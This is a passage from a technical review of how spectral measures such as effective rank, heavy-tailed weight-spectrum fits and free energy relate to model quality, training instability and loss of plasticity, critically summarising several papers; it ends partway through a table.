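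These experiments show that narrow models have a handicap, but they don't explain why loss rises late in training, since a model's width doesn't change during training. Only timing links the bottleneck to the collapse, and the match is imperfect. The collapse appeared only in models smaller than 410 million parameters, so the 410-million-parameter model may have saturated without it. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that all small models should saturate, because Pythia was the only suitable model family with enough public checkpoints.

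### Two kinds of low rank

The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Diff-eRank compares how a text's tokens spread out in the last layer of a trained model and an untrained one. Godey and colleagues compare a model's unembedding matrix with the same matrix earlier in training.

A model's representations of a single text can have low rank even when its unembedding matrix has high rank. The token representations in a cooking recipe might use 30 directions and those in a legal contract a different 30, while the unembedding matrix uses all the available directions because the model applies it to every kind of text.

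Li and colleagues found that agreement with short-range word statistics grows while the effective rank of activations rises. Kulkarni and colleagues summarise this finding backwards, saying that low rank leads to more memorisation.

### 108 models with known settings

Public models differ in too many ways to show whether rank matters, so Kulkarni and colleagues trained their own, using the OLMo design. The models come in six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings and widths from 64 to 768. The standard run used batches of 32 sequences and 8 billion tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. In other runs, they changed the batch size, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step), learning rate, final learning rate or number of tokens.

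They count 18 runs per size, but the standard run appears in all five groups of settings. Unless they trained it several times, only about 14 of the 18 runs are different, which makes about 84 separate models in total, not 108.

Models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix generally had a lower loss on the Pile, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. Among the smallest models with a loss near 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest effective rank.

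Across all the models, the rank correlation between loss and effective rank was −0.70 for the unembedding matrix and +0.77 for the activations. Better models therefore tended to have a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix but a lower one in the activations, so someone who measured only one of these could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Both correlations mostly disappear after adjustment. Adjusting linearly for model size and number of tokens reduces them to −0.21 and −0.01. Adjusting for all the training settings gives −0.13 and −0.12, and neither is statistically significant. Another table in the paper gives −0.26 for the unembedding matrix, which is still weak, and the difference is unexplained. Adding either rank to a formula that already includes size, compute and tokens explains less than an additional 1 per cent of the variance.

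When Kulkarni and colleagues subtracted the predictions of a scaling law instead, the correlations stayed at −0.72 and +0.73. The scaling law probably fitted these very small models badly and left much of the influence of size in place, since the simple linear adjustment removed most of the correlation.

They also tested the models in four other ways:

- **Unfamiliar text.** Loss on programming languages closely followed loss on the Pile. Effective rank was a much less consistent guide.
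- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the models further on Python code or mathematical web pages. The rank of the unembedding matrix didn't reliably predict the resulting loss.
- **Forgetting.** After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on the Pile whatever their original rank. Those with the lowest rank tended to do best.
- **Quantisation.** Storing weights with fewer bits did most damage to models with very low rank. Some of the smallest models had a good loss and an extremely low rank beforehand, and became much worse afterwards.

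The strongest evidence for rank comes from quantisation, where rank revealed a weakness that the loss before quantisation didn't, possibly because rounding has to cover the few large directions and loses detail in the small ones. However, the models that suffered most had weak weight decay, which may make quantisation harder in other ways. After adjustment for the training settings, the correlation between rank and loss after quantisation was only −0.21.

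### Settings that change rank

Training settings affect both effective rank and loss, often in different ways:

| Change | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, same number of tokens | rises, especially in small models | improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the smallest models, better in larger ones up to a point |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | depends strongly on model size |
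| Final learning rate of 10% of the peak instead of 0–1% | rises | worsens |
| More tokens, in larger batches | rises | improves |

Comparing models by rank can be misleading when they were trained with different batch sizes. With a small batch, frequent tokens dominate each update and repeatedly push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions, which lowers its effective rank. Rare tokens appear too irregularly to balance this. Larger batches average over more text and keep the rank up. But with a fixed number of training tokens, a model trained with a batch size of 512 gets one-sixteenth as many updates as one trained with a batch size of 32, so it may learn less despite its higher rank.

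An untrained model has learned nothing, yet its unembedding matrix can have nearly the highest possible effective rank. If the matrix has 50,304 rows, one for each token in Kulkarni and colleagues' vocabulary, and 64 columns of independent random numbers, all its singular values lie within about 4 per cent of their average, so its effective rank is almost exactly 64, the maximum. A high rank in the unembedding matrix can therefore mean that training has spread information over many directions, or that training hasn't yet done much.

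For the last row of the table, Kulkarni and colleagues raised the number of tokens from 8 billion to 128 billion and, to keep training times manageable, also raised the batch size from 32 to 512. Larger batches raise rank even when the number of tokens stays the same, so these runs can't show that more data raises it.

Design choices also affect effective rank and loss. Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Sharing the matrix raised the effective rank of the smallest model from 49 to 56 per cent of its maximum and made its loss slightly worse, from 6.68 to 6.78. In the largest model, it raised effective rank from 85 to 88 per cent and improved loss slightly, from 4.62 to 4.59.

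### Low rank without a late decline

To test whether low rank causes saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The architectures differed only in the order of operations. Pythia's attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel on the same input, while OLMo's feed-forward layer receives the result of attention.

| Run | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss late in training |
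|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | drops sharply | rises |
| OLMo-14M, same configuration | no collapse | no rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens in batches of 32 | falls gradually to a much lower level | no rise |

The matched run shows that a small model can go through this much training without getting worse. The model's rank never collapsed in that run, so it provides little evidence about low rank. That evidence comes from the shorter run, where the model lost much of its effective rank and kept improving or held steady.

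That run used less than 3 per cent as many tokens as Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion, so the run may have ended before a decline could begin. But because its batches were small, it still made about 122,000 updates, close to Pythia's 143,000. The comparison is fair if saturation depends on the number of updates, but not if it depends on the amount of text.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. The shorter run supports the claim that it isn't sufficient. None of the three runs got worse while its rank stayed high, so they can't show that low rank isn't necessary. Pythia-410M might be such a case, if its loss did rise without its rank collapsing.

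How fast the rank falls may matter more than its level, since Pythia's rank dropped abruptly and OLMo's declined slowly. Pythia-14M's largest singular value was also much higher than those of the OLMo versions. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's side-by-side layers contribute to the problem, but each design was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

### How far do these results reach?

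There are signs that rank may matter more as models grow. When Kulkarni and colleagues looked at each model size separately and adjusted for training settings, the correlation between rank and loss was 0.02 for the smallest models and −0.48 for the largest. Of the six correlations, only the −0.48 is statistically significant, and it rests on 18 observations with four or five adjustments. Even the largest of these models has only 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the weak overall result may not hold for a model a thousand times larger, and the trend may not continue.

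Their study also concentrates on one weight matrix, and others may behave differently. They measured activations only at the last layer and the final token. They never changed the rank directly while keeping everything else the same, so they can't rule out that rank itself has some effect.

The results for activations were more encouraging in fine-tuning. Adding their effective rank to a formula based on size, compute and tokens explained a further 7 per cent of the variance in loss after fine-tuning on Python, and 3 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematical text. Both times, higher rank went with lower loss after adjustment for other factors. Kulkarni and colleagues discount this result because the effect was much smaller on the mathematical text, but activation rank might still help predict how well a model will respond to more training.

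### A small result in favour of rank

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of small reasoning models developed at Meta, reports a similar pattern. The researchers pretrained four versions with different peak learning rates, each on about a trillion tokens. They then gave all four the same mid-training, a shorter stage on selected texts, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects.

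| Peak learning rate | RankMe after pretraining | MMLU after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 22.0 | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| 0.002 | 20.2 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| 0.001 | 14.2 | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| 0.0004 | 7.8 | 27.5% | 27.6% |

After pretraining, all four versions scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so MMLU could hardly distinguish them. Their RankMe values already put them in their final order. If this held more widely, developers could drop weak candidates before paying for mid-training.

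Zhao and colleagues call the study preliminary. It has only four runs, and a random ranking would put all four in the right order one time in 24. The learning rate also predicts the final order perfectly, and using it doesn't require computing a spectrum. RankMe would be useful if it could separate runs with the same learning rate, but the experiment can't test this because it has only one run at each rate. The comparison also leaves out the pretraining loss, which is easier to obtain than RankMe and more sensitive than a multiple-choice test that the models can barely do.

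Their result is compatible with Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that the learning rate hardly affects the rank of the unembedding matrix, because RankMe here measures activations rather than weights. The values are also very low: even a RankMe of 22 is less than 4 per cent of the width of the narrowest model in the family, which has 576 hidden dimensions. Zhao and colleagues don't report which texts they used or how many, and not subtracting the mean from the activations could explain part of the low values. But if the runs with low learning rates really did use so few directions, they would resemble the partly collapsed runs that rank identified in image models, which is where it worked best.

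### When is a comparison by rank fair?

Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing ranks only between models with matching training settings, and always alongside ordinary tests. In practice, the models need the same architecture, width, vocabulary, training text, number of tokens, batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. The ranks must also come from the same matrix, layer, inputs and type of spectrum. OLMo and Pythia don't meet these conditions, and neither do a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one.

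A developer can vary one setting to study its effect, as Zhao and colleagues did with the learning rate. The difference in rank then shows how that setting affects the spectrum, but not whether the model with the higher rank is better. For batch size and weight decay, whether it was better depended on the size of the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also advise against stopping a run because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had fairly low rank.

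For runs that meet these conditions, the loss is usually a better measure than rank. Language models with the same vocabulary can all predict the same unseen text, so their losses are directly comparable, unlike those of self-supervised vision models. Rank is therefore useful only if it adds information that the loss doesn't provide. The most promising uses are predicting how well a model will withstand quantisation and how much it will improve with further training. A developer can check the first directly by quantising the model and measuring its loss again. Checking the second directly takes much more compute, so an early signal would be more useful there. To find out whether rank provides one, researchers would need to train many models with identical settings and different random seeds, then test whether rank after pretraining improves on a forecast from the loss alone.

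## What do the spectra of the weights add?

The effective rank of the unembedding matrix added little information beyond the loss, but that matrix is only one of a model's weight matrices. Other researchers fit a curve to the spectrum of every layer and try to judge a model from its weights alone. If this worked, people who download a model could check its quality without test data or any knowledge of how its developers trained it.

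### What a random matrix looks like

Before training, a layer's weights are independent random numbers, so random-matrix theory predicts their spectrum. Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $N$ rows, $M$ columns and $N \geq M$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its entries. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ then follow the same Marchenko–Pastur law as unstructured activations. Almost all of them lie between

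$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2.$$

Researchers call this range the bulk. Some matrices in OpenAI's first GPT model have 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so if their entries were random with variance 1, their bulk would end at 2.25.

Training pushes some eigenvalues out of the bulk. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney describe the stages in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). At first, a few large eigenvalues, or spikes, are separate from the bulk. In the last stage, the eigenvalues form a heavy tail with no gap between signal and noise, and the random-matrix law no longer fits.

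Stable rank falls in both stages, and a single direction can make it fall a long way. The random 3,072 by 768 matrix has a stable rank of about $768/2.25 = 341$. If training raises one eigenvalue to 22.5 and leaves the others unchanged, stable rank drops to 35.

A heavy tail can arise because the weights have become correlated or because some individual weights are very large. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that noise in training could produce the large weights. Shuffling a matrix's entries helps separate the two causes, since it destroys correlations but keeps every weight's size. If the tail disappears after shuffling, it came from correlations.

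### Fitting the tail

Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation holds that training restrains a network even when nobody adds a penalty for complexity, and that a heavier tail is a sign of better training. Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher measures the tail by fitting a power law to the density of the larger eigenvalues:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-a}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \leq \lambda \leq \lambda_{\max}.$$

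A smaller tail exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. Martin and Mahoney call this exponent $\alpha$, but it isn't the spectral decay exponent, which describes how the $k$-th largest eigenvalue falls with $k$. If the density falls as $\lambda^{-a}$, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ falls as $\lambda^{-(a-1)}$, so

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-1/(a-1)}.$$

A tail exponent of 2 therefore corresponds to a decay exponent of 1, and a tail exponent of 4 to a decay exponent of one-third. The decay exponent gets smaller as the tail exponent gets larger.

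For a tail of $n$ eigenvalues, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat a = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

Suppose a layer's nine largest eigenvalues are 30, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2. If we fit a power law to the tail, the exponent depends on which eigenvalue we start from. WeightWatcher tries different starting points and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the actual and fitted cumulative distributions.

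| Tail starts at | Eigenvalues used | Tail exponent | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.98 | 0.158 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.14 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.35 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.51 | 0.200 |

The tool would start the fit at 2.5 and report an exponent of 2.08, although starting at 2 fits almost as well. The standard error of an exponent $a$ estimated from $n$ tail eigenvalues is roughly $(a-1)/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.38 here. Real layers have more eigenvalues, but even with 100 in the tail, an exponent of 3 has a standard error of 0.2.

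These differences matter because the theory uses particular values to judge how well a layer is trained. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which a layer with a value between 2 and 4 is well trained, one below 2 has overfitted, and one above 4 is under-trained. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, extend the well-trained range to 5 or 6 and call 2 the ideal value. They also warn that the fit is very sensitive to where the tail starts.

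The range of 2 to 4 partly reflects what is common in public models. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) covers nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures, and 70 to 80 per cent of the matrices had exponents in that range. Another 10 to 20 per cent had exponents below 2, so if a value below 2 always meant overfitting, many layers in widely used models would be overfitted. The fitting method also works best between 2 and 4, as Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) explain in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*.

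### The test on public models

That paper, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2021, was the first large test of the idea. Martin and colleagues collected hundreds of public models and compared measures of their weights with the accuracies that other people had reported. Their main measure, weighted alpha, combines the tail exponent with the largest eigenvalue and averages over the model's $L$ layers:

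$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}.$$

Lower values of weighted alpha should mean a better model. The researchers compared it with two simpler measures that need no power-law fit: the Frobenius norm, which depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, and the spectral norm, which depends only on the largest. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$) that each measure explained within four series of image models.

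| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All three measures did well, and the spectral norm beat weighted alpha in two of the four series. But in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate, so counting layers would also have picked out the best and worst models.

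Weighted alpha failed, however, in a comparison of two language models. OpenAI trained the original GPT on poorer data than GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers, yet GPT had the lower weighted alpha (7.01 against 9.62), which should indicate the better model. The tail exponent alone favoured GPT-2 small, whose layers all had exponents of 6 or less, while some layers of GPT reached 12. Martin and colleagues conclude that the exponent can detect poor training when the norms can't. This is plausible, but the evidence is one pair of models, and the exponent was chosen after weighted alpha had failed. Among the larger GPT-2 models, the average exponent hardly changed with size (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81).

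*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* makes the broadest comparison, but also the least informative one. It summarises results for 108 of more than 400 models, keeping only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the measures and test error. Because it leaves out architectures with a negative correlation, readers can't tell how often the method works.

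Weights contain information about accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) ranked small image networks by accuracy using simple statistics of their weights, with an $R^2$ above 0.98. But its predictors were trained on other networks whose accuracy was known, whereas WeightWatcher applies a fixed rule to each new model.

### Trends that reverse within groups

A trend across a collection of models can disappear or reverse within each group of them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have tail exponents of 2.5 and 3 and accuracies of 90 and 88 per cent, and two deep ones have exponents of 4 and 4.5 and accuracies of 95 and 93 per cent. The network with the lower exponent is more accurate at each depth, but accuracy tends to rise with the exponent across all four.

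In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found this pattern in their own measures. They analysed about 150 image models from a contest on predicting accuracy. The models came in groups, and those within a group had the same depth and differed only in training settings such as batch size and weight decay. In every group the tail exponent fell as accuracy improved, as their theory predicts, but it rose with accuracy when they pooled the groups for one of the contest's two tasks. For the same task, the spectral norm fell as accuracy improved across the pooled models, as expected, but tended to rise within groups.

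This helps explain why the spectral norm did so well in the 2021 test, where the models differed mainly in depth. Martin and Mahoney see the two measures as complementary, with one suited to comparing training settings and the other to comparing architectures. That is reasonable for someone with a whole family of models, but it doesn't help much with a single downloaded model, because there is no group to compare it with.

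Size also complicates the thresholds. The exponent at which a layer starts to look random depends on the ratio of its rows to its columns, and the large attention matrices in language models generally have higher exponents than the layers of image models. Martin and Mahoney excluded layers with exponents of 8 or more from their averages, reasoning that the fit was poor or the layer was close to random. A model with many badly trained layers could therefore look better than it is.

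### A retest with newer weights

The strongest evidence against the older measures comes from *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-wrote. The paper repeats the test with the older weights, then with those the torchvision library offered in May 2026, and adds a new measure, the free energy of the last layer. For all three measures, a negative rank correlation with accuracy supports the theory behind them.

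| Image models | Weighted alpha | Tail exponent | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, old weights | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| ResNet, 2026 weights | −0.20 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet together, old weights | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Models without dropout, 2026 weights | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout, 2026 weights | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, 2026 weights | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

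Weighted alpha ranked the old ResNets perfectly but the new ones barely at all. The architectures are the same, so the difference must come from training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that heavy optimisation may have over-regularised the new weights. The old correlation may also have depended on the training recipe being much the same at each depth.

Free energy does better on the new weights, but only for models that don't use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the last layer. It also fails for vision transformers. Wilson and colleagues offer reasons for both exceptions and exclude both groups from their main figure of −0.71.

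The new measure comes from Bayesian statistics. It estimates how well a network's features could explain the training data, and under the paper's assumptions it needs only the last layer's weights. With the scale chosen to minimise it, free energy is a constant plus

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

This term is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. An even spectrum therefore lowers free energy, just as it raises effective rank, but free energy is much more sensitive to very small eigenvalues. For example, the term is lower for the spectrum 7, 1, 1, 1 (0.21) than for 4.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 (0.26), even though effective rank computed from eigenvalues is higher for the second.

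Wilson and colleagues fit trained spectra with a family of heavy-tailed distributions and prove that free energy is best at a particular level of heaviness. But the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum of an untrained layer, has the lowest free energy of all. They explain that a network with random weights generally can't fit a complex training set, so among the networks that do fit it, the one with the most random-looking spectrum scores best. The theory gives some reason for weight spectra to predict quality, but it doesn't support a rule that a lower tail exponent, meaning a heavier tail, is always better.

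For language models, Wilson and colleagues report correlations of −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be statistically significant. They used the unembedding matrix for Pythia and didn't adjust for model size. But in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, size and training settings explained most of the correlation between the unembedding matrix's effective rank and loss.

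Free energy also follows test loss closely during training, with correlations above 0.9 for two ResNet-50 runs and for Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. For the image models, Wilson and colleagues set the scale using the epoch with the lowest test error, which requires test data, although the method is supposed to work without it. When they set the scale from each epoch's weights alone, the correlation was very poor. Pythia didn't have this problem, but in Pythia-12B the attention layers' query and key weights mostly gave strong correlations in the wrong direction.

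Changing the spectrum would be a better test than comparing finished models. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies the Muon optimiser to give weight matrices heavier tails. The modified optimiser lowered the average tail exponent and improved performance in both a LLaMA language model and a ResNet. This gives some support to Martin and Mahoney, but the optimiser also reduced the norms of the LLaMA weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heavier tails.

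### Random labels and lost generalisation

A heavy tail shows that training has changed a network's weights a great deal, but a network can develop one without learning anything useful. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly shuffling the labels. The images then contained no information about their labels, so no network could beat 10 per cent accuracy on new images except by luck. The ResNet-18 still reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training set by memorising it, and the heavy-tailed distribution fitted its weights very well.

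After that point, free energy followed the loss on new images (correlation 0.82). Accuracy can't improve on this task, so lower loss means the network is less confident in its guesses. Free energy couldn't distinguish the trained network from an untrained one, so it is usable only for comparing networks that already fit their training data.

Grokking lets researchers compare memorising and generalising in the same network. Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, far longer than usual, to see whether generalisation would last. They used no weight decay. The network's accuracy on new images peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while it still classified its training images perfectly. They call this anti-grokking.

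| | Before generalising | At peak accuracy | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Tail exponent, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The exponent distinguishes the two kinds of failure, since it is high before the network generalises and low after it stops generalising. Prakash and Martin write that the exponent averages about 2 at peak accuracy, as their theory predicts, but their table gives 2.9. The exponent dropped below 2 just after accuracy had fallen sharply, so it gave no early warning of the decline.

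They rely more on what they call correlation traps. To find them, WeightWatcher shuffles a matrix's entries and looks for eigenvalues far above the random bulk. Shuffling removes correlations, so a remaining spike means the entries themselves are unusual, for example because their average has moved away from zero. A fairly small shift is enough to produce a spike. In a 200 by 200 layer whose entries have variance 1, an average of 0.2 produces an eigenvalue of about 10, whereas the largest would be about 4 if the entries were random with an average of zero.

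Neither layer had any traps before the decline. At the end, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the network lost very little accuracy, but the first layer still ended with two traps and the second with one. Finding a trap therefore doesn't mean a model has lost much of its ability to generalise.

Prakash and Martin saw a similar collapse in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Traps appeared there too, but the tail exponent rose instead of falling, reaching 3.1 in the embedding layer. The power law also extended over the whole spectrum, which made the fits unreliable, so Prakash and Martin recommend inspecting the spectra by eye. They also report many layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that this could hurt performance but don't show that it does.

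### Can spectra warn of unstable training?

Large training runs sometimes fail because of a numerical fault that does damage long before the loss rises. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of one such fault in FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention. When FlashAttention runs with too little precision, its rounding errors can keep pushing the weights in the same few directions.

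Small errors of this kind build up because they always point the same way. After 10,000 samples, their sum is 10,000 times as large as after one, while the sum of random errors is only about 100 times as large. The fault should therefore concentrate the spectrum of recent changes to the weights.

Huang and colleagues trained language models with 8 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1 billion, and deliberately reduced the precision in some runs. They calculated the spectrum of the change in the weights over the previous 500 steps. In the run with the most severe fault, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. The table shows that run at step 15,000, when the loss was still falling.

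| Measure at step 15,000 | Weights | Change over the last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank, compared with the healthy run | 96% | 51% |
| Effective rank, compared with the healthy run | 97% | 87% |

The weights themselves looked almost normal, because the changes accumulated since the start of training masked the recent damage. The size of the recent change was also near normal, at 104 per cent of the healthy run's. Only the spectrum of that change showed the fault clearly, about 4,000 steps before the loss did.

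Attention uses the query and key weights only as a product, so Huang and colleagues also measured how the updates changed that product. This made milder faults easier to see. In one faulty run, the loss rose at about step 36,000. At step 35,000, its effective rank was 26 per cent below the healthy run's when they measured the product, and 17 per cent below when they measured the separate weights. With the mildest fault, the gaps were 10 and 3.5 per cent, but the researchers report no rise in loss for that run. The lower effective rank could have been a false alarm, or training may have stopped too soon for the failure to appear.

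The causal evidence for this method is stronger than for most spectral monitors, because the researchers introduced the fault themselves and predicted its effect on the spectrum. But they tested only one run at each level of severity, and they had a healthy run for comparison, which a developer training a frontier model can't normally afford. Healthy updates can also have low rank, so low rank alone isn't a warning, and the developer would need to learn from smaller runs how much the spectrum varies when nothing is wrong.

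## Does falling rank show that a network is losing its ability to learn?

After long training, some networks learn a new task more slowly than a freshly initialised network would, even if training had no numerical faults. They have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning when the data or the targets change. This differs from forgetting, since a network that has lost plasticity may still do well on its old tasks. Effective rank often falls at the same time, so many researchers have treated falling rank as a symptom of plasticity loss, or even its cause.

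Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its training target for an action is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q(s', a')$ is the network's own estimate for action $a'$ in that state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the best estimate for the next state is 50. The target is 50.5. If the network later revises that estimate to 60, the target becomes 60.4, although nothing in the environment has changed. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It means that the network has to keep fitting new targets that partly come from itself.

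### The original claim

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that bootstrapping makes a large network behave like a small one. They measured the last hidden layer's activations with a threshold rank, the smallest number of singular values that make up 99 per cent of the total:

$$r_{0.01}(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \geq 0.99\Big\}.$$

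They call this threshold rank "effective rank", but it can differ greatly from the entropy-based measure. If a layer has one singular value of 100 and 511 of 0.01, its threshold rank is 407 and its entropy-based effective rank is 1.6.

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard Q-learning network, on recorded play from Atari video games. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent can't try out actions. After an initial period, the threshold rank fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units, and the agent's scores generally fell with it. Training on four times as much data didn't prevent the fall. When agents played the games themselves, more training updates per step of play made the rank collapse earlier and the scores worse. But the number of updates could have affected rank and scores separately, so this doesn't show that either caused the other.

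Kumar and colleagues found more direct evidence in a small grid world, where the correct values are known. As rank fell, a linear readout of the features became worse at reproducing them. Rank didn't collapse when they trained the network on the correct values. It also didn't collapse in a related test where they replaced bootstrapped targets with the total rewards that followed each action.

Rank still collapsed when they reinitialised the network before each new round of targets. This supports their view that bootstrapping causes the collapse, but it also makes low rank weaker evidence that a network has lost plasticity. A new network has no earlier training that could have damaged it, so at least some of the low rank must come from the targets.

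One mathematical model shows how bootstrapping can make a spectrum less even. In the simplest case, each round multiplies the existing contribution of reward pattern $i$ by a factor $s_i$ below 1, then adds the reward again. After $k$ rounds, the pattern's weight is $1 + s_i + \dots + s_i^{k-1}$. Two patterns with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 start with equal weights, reach 4.1 and 1.9 after five rounds, and eventually approach 10 and 2. Because the ratio levels off at five to one, this model explains a gradual decline better than an abrupt collapse. A second model is a deep network with only linear layers. Its large singular values grow much faster than its small ones, and its rank falls when the targets are close to the network's current estimates.

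### Testing the ability to learn directly

A falling rank is at most indirect evidence of lost plasticity. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly. They trained each of several checkpoints of Atari agents to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and recorded the error after a fixed number of steps. Later checkpoints had modestly higher error on average in most of the games tested.

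They also trained networks on 30 successive sets of random targets for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting each new set, while the largest ones became better. This decline, which they call capacity loss, therefore depends on how large the network is relative to its task.

Lyle and colleagues measure rank by dividing the activation matrix by the square root of its number of rows and counting the singular values above 0.01. This feature rank depends on the size of the activations as well as their spread. If every activation in the toy layer shrank to a thousandth of its value, the feature rank would fall from 4 to 0, but the threshold rank would stay at 4 and the effective rank at 3.58. Lyle and colleagues wanted the measure to depend on size because an agent that rarely receives a reward can learn to predict zero for every state, and its features may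 shrink towards zero too.

Feature rank fell consistently in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but not in games with frequent rewards. The networks' ability to fit new targets also declined in some games with frequent rewards, so this ability can decline without a consistent fall in feature rank.

In games where Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, plays worse than people do, agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, and those with high rank tended to do better. In one run on a version of Pong, the agent's features collapsed and later recovered, and it learned the game only after the recovery. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank appears necessary for progress but isn't sufficient.

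### Thousands of tasks in a row

Plasticity loss also occurs in ordinary image classification, which doesn't use bootstrapping, so bootstrapping can't be its only cause. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

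In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five new classes of photograph at a time and kept training it on the old ones. Once it had all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 per cent below that of a network trained from scratch on the same images. In a third experiment, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The threshold rank, which they call stable rank, fell sharply in both of these experiments.

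These tests mostly switch abruptly from one task to the next. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is milder when tasks change gradually, but Dohare and colleagues also saw it in a small regression problem whose inputs changed slowly.

Dohare and colleagues compared several training methods on up to 800 versions of the handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Here they used the entropy-based effective rank. With ordinary backpropagation, rank fell, the weights grew, and more units stopped responding to any image. The table compares the other methods with ordinary backpropagation.

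| Method | Loss of plasticity | Inactive units | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | smaller | keep increasing | lower |
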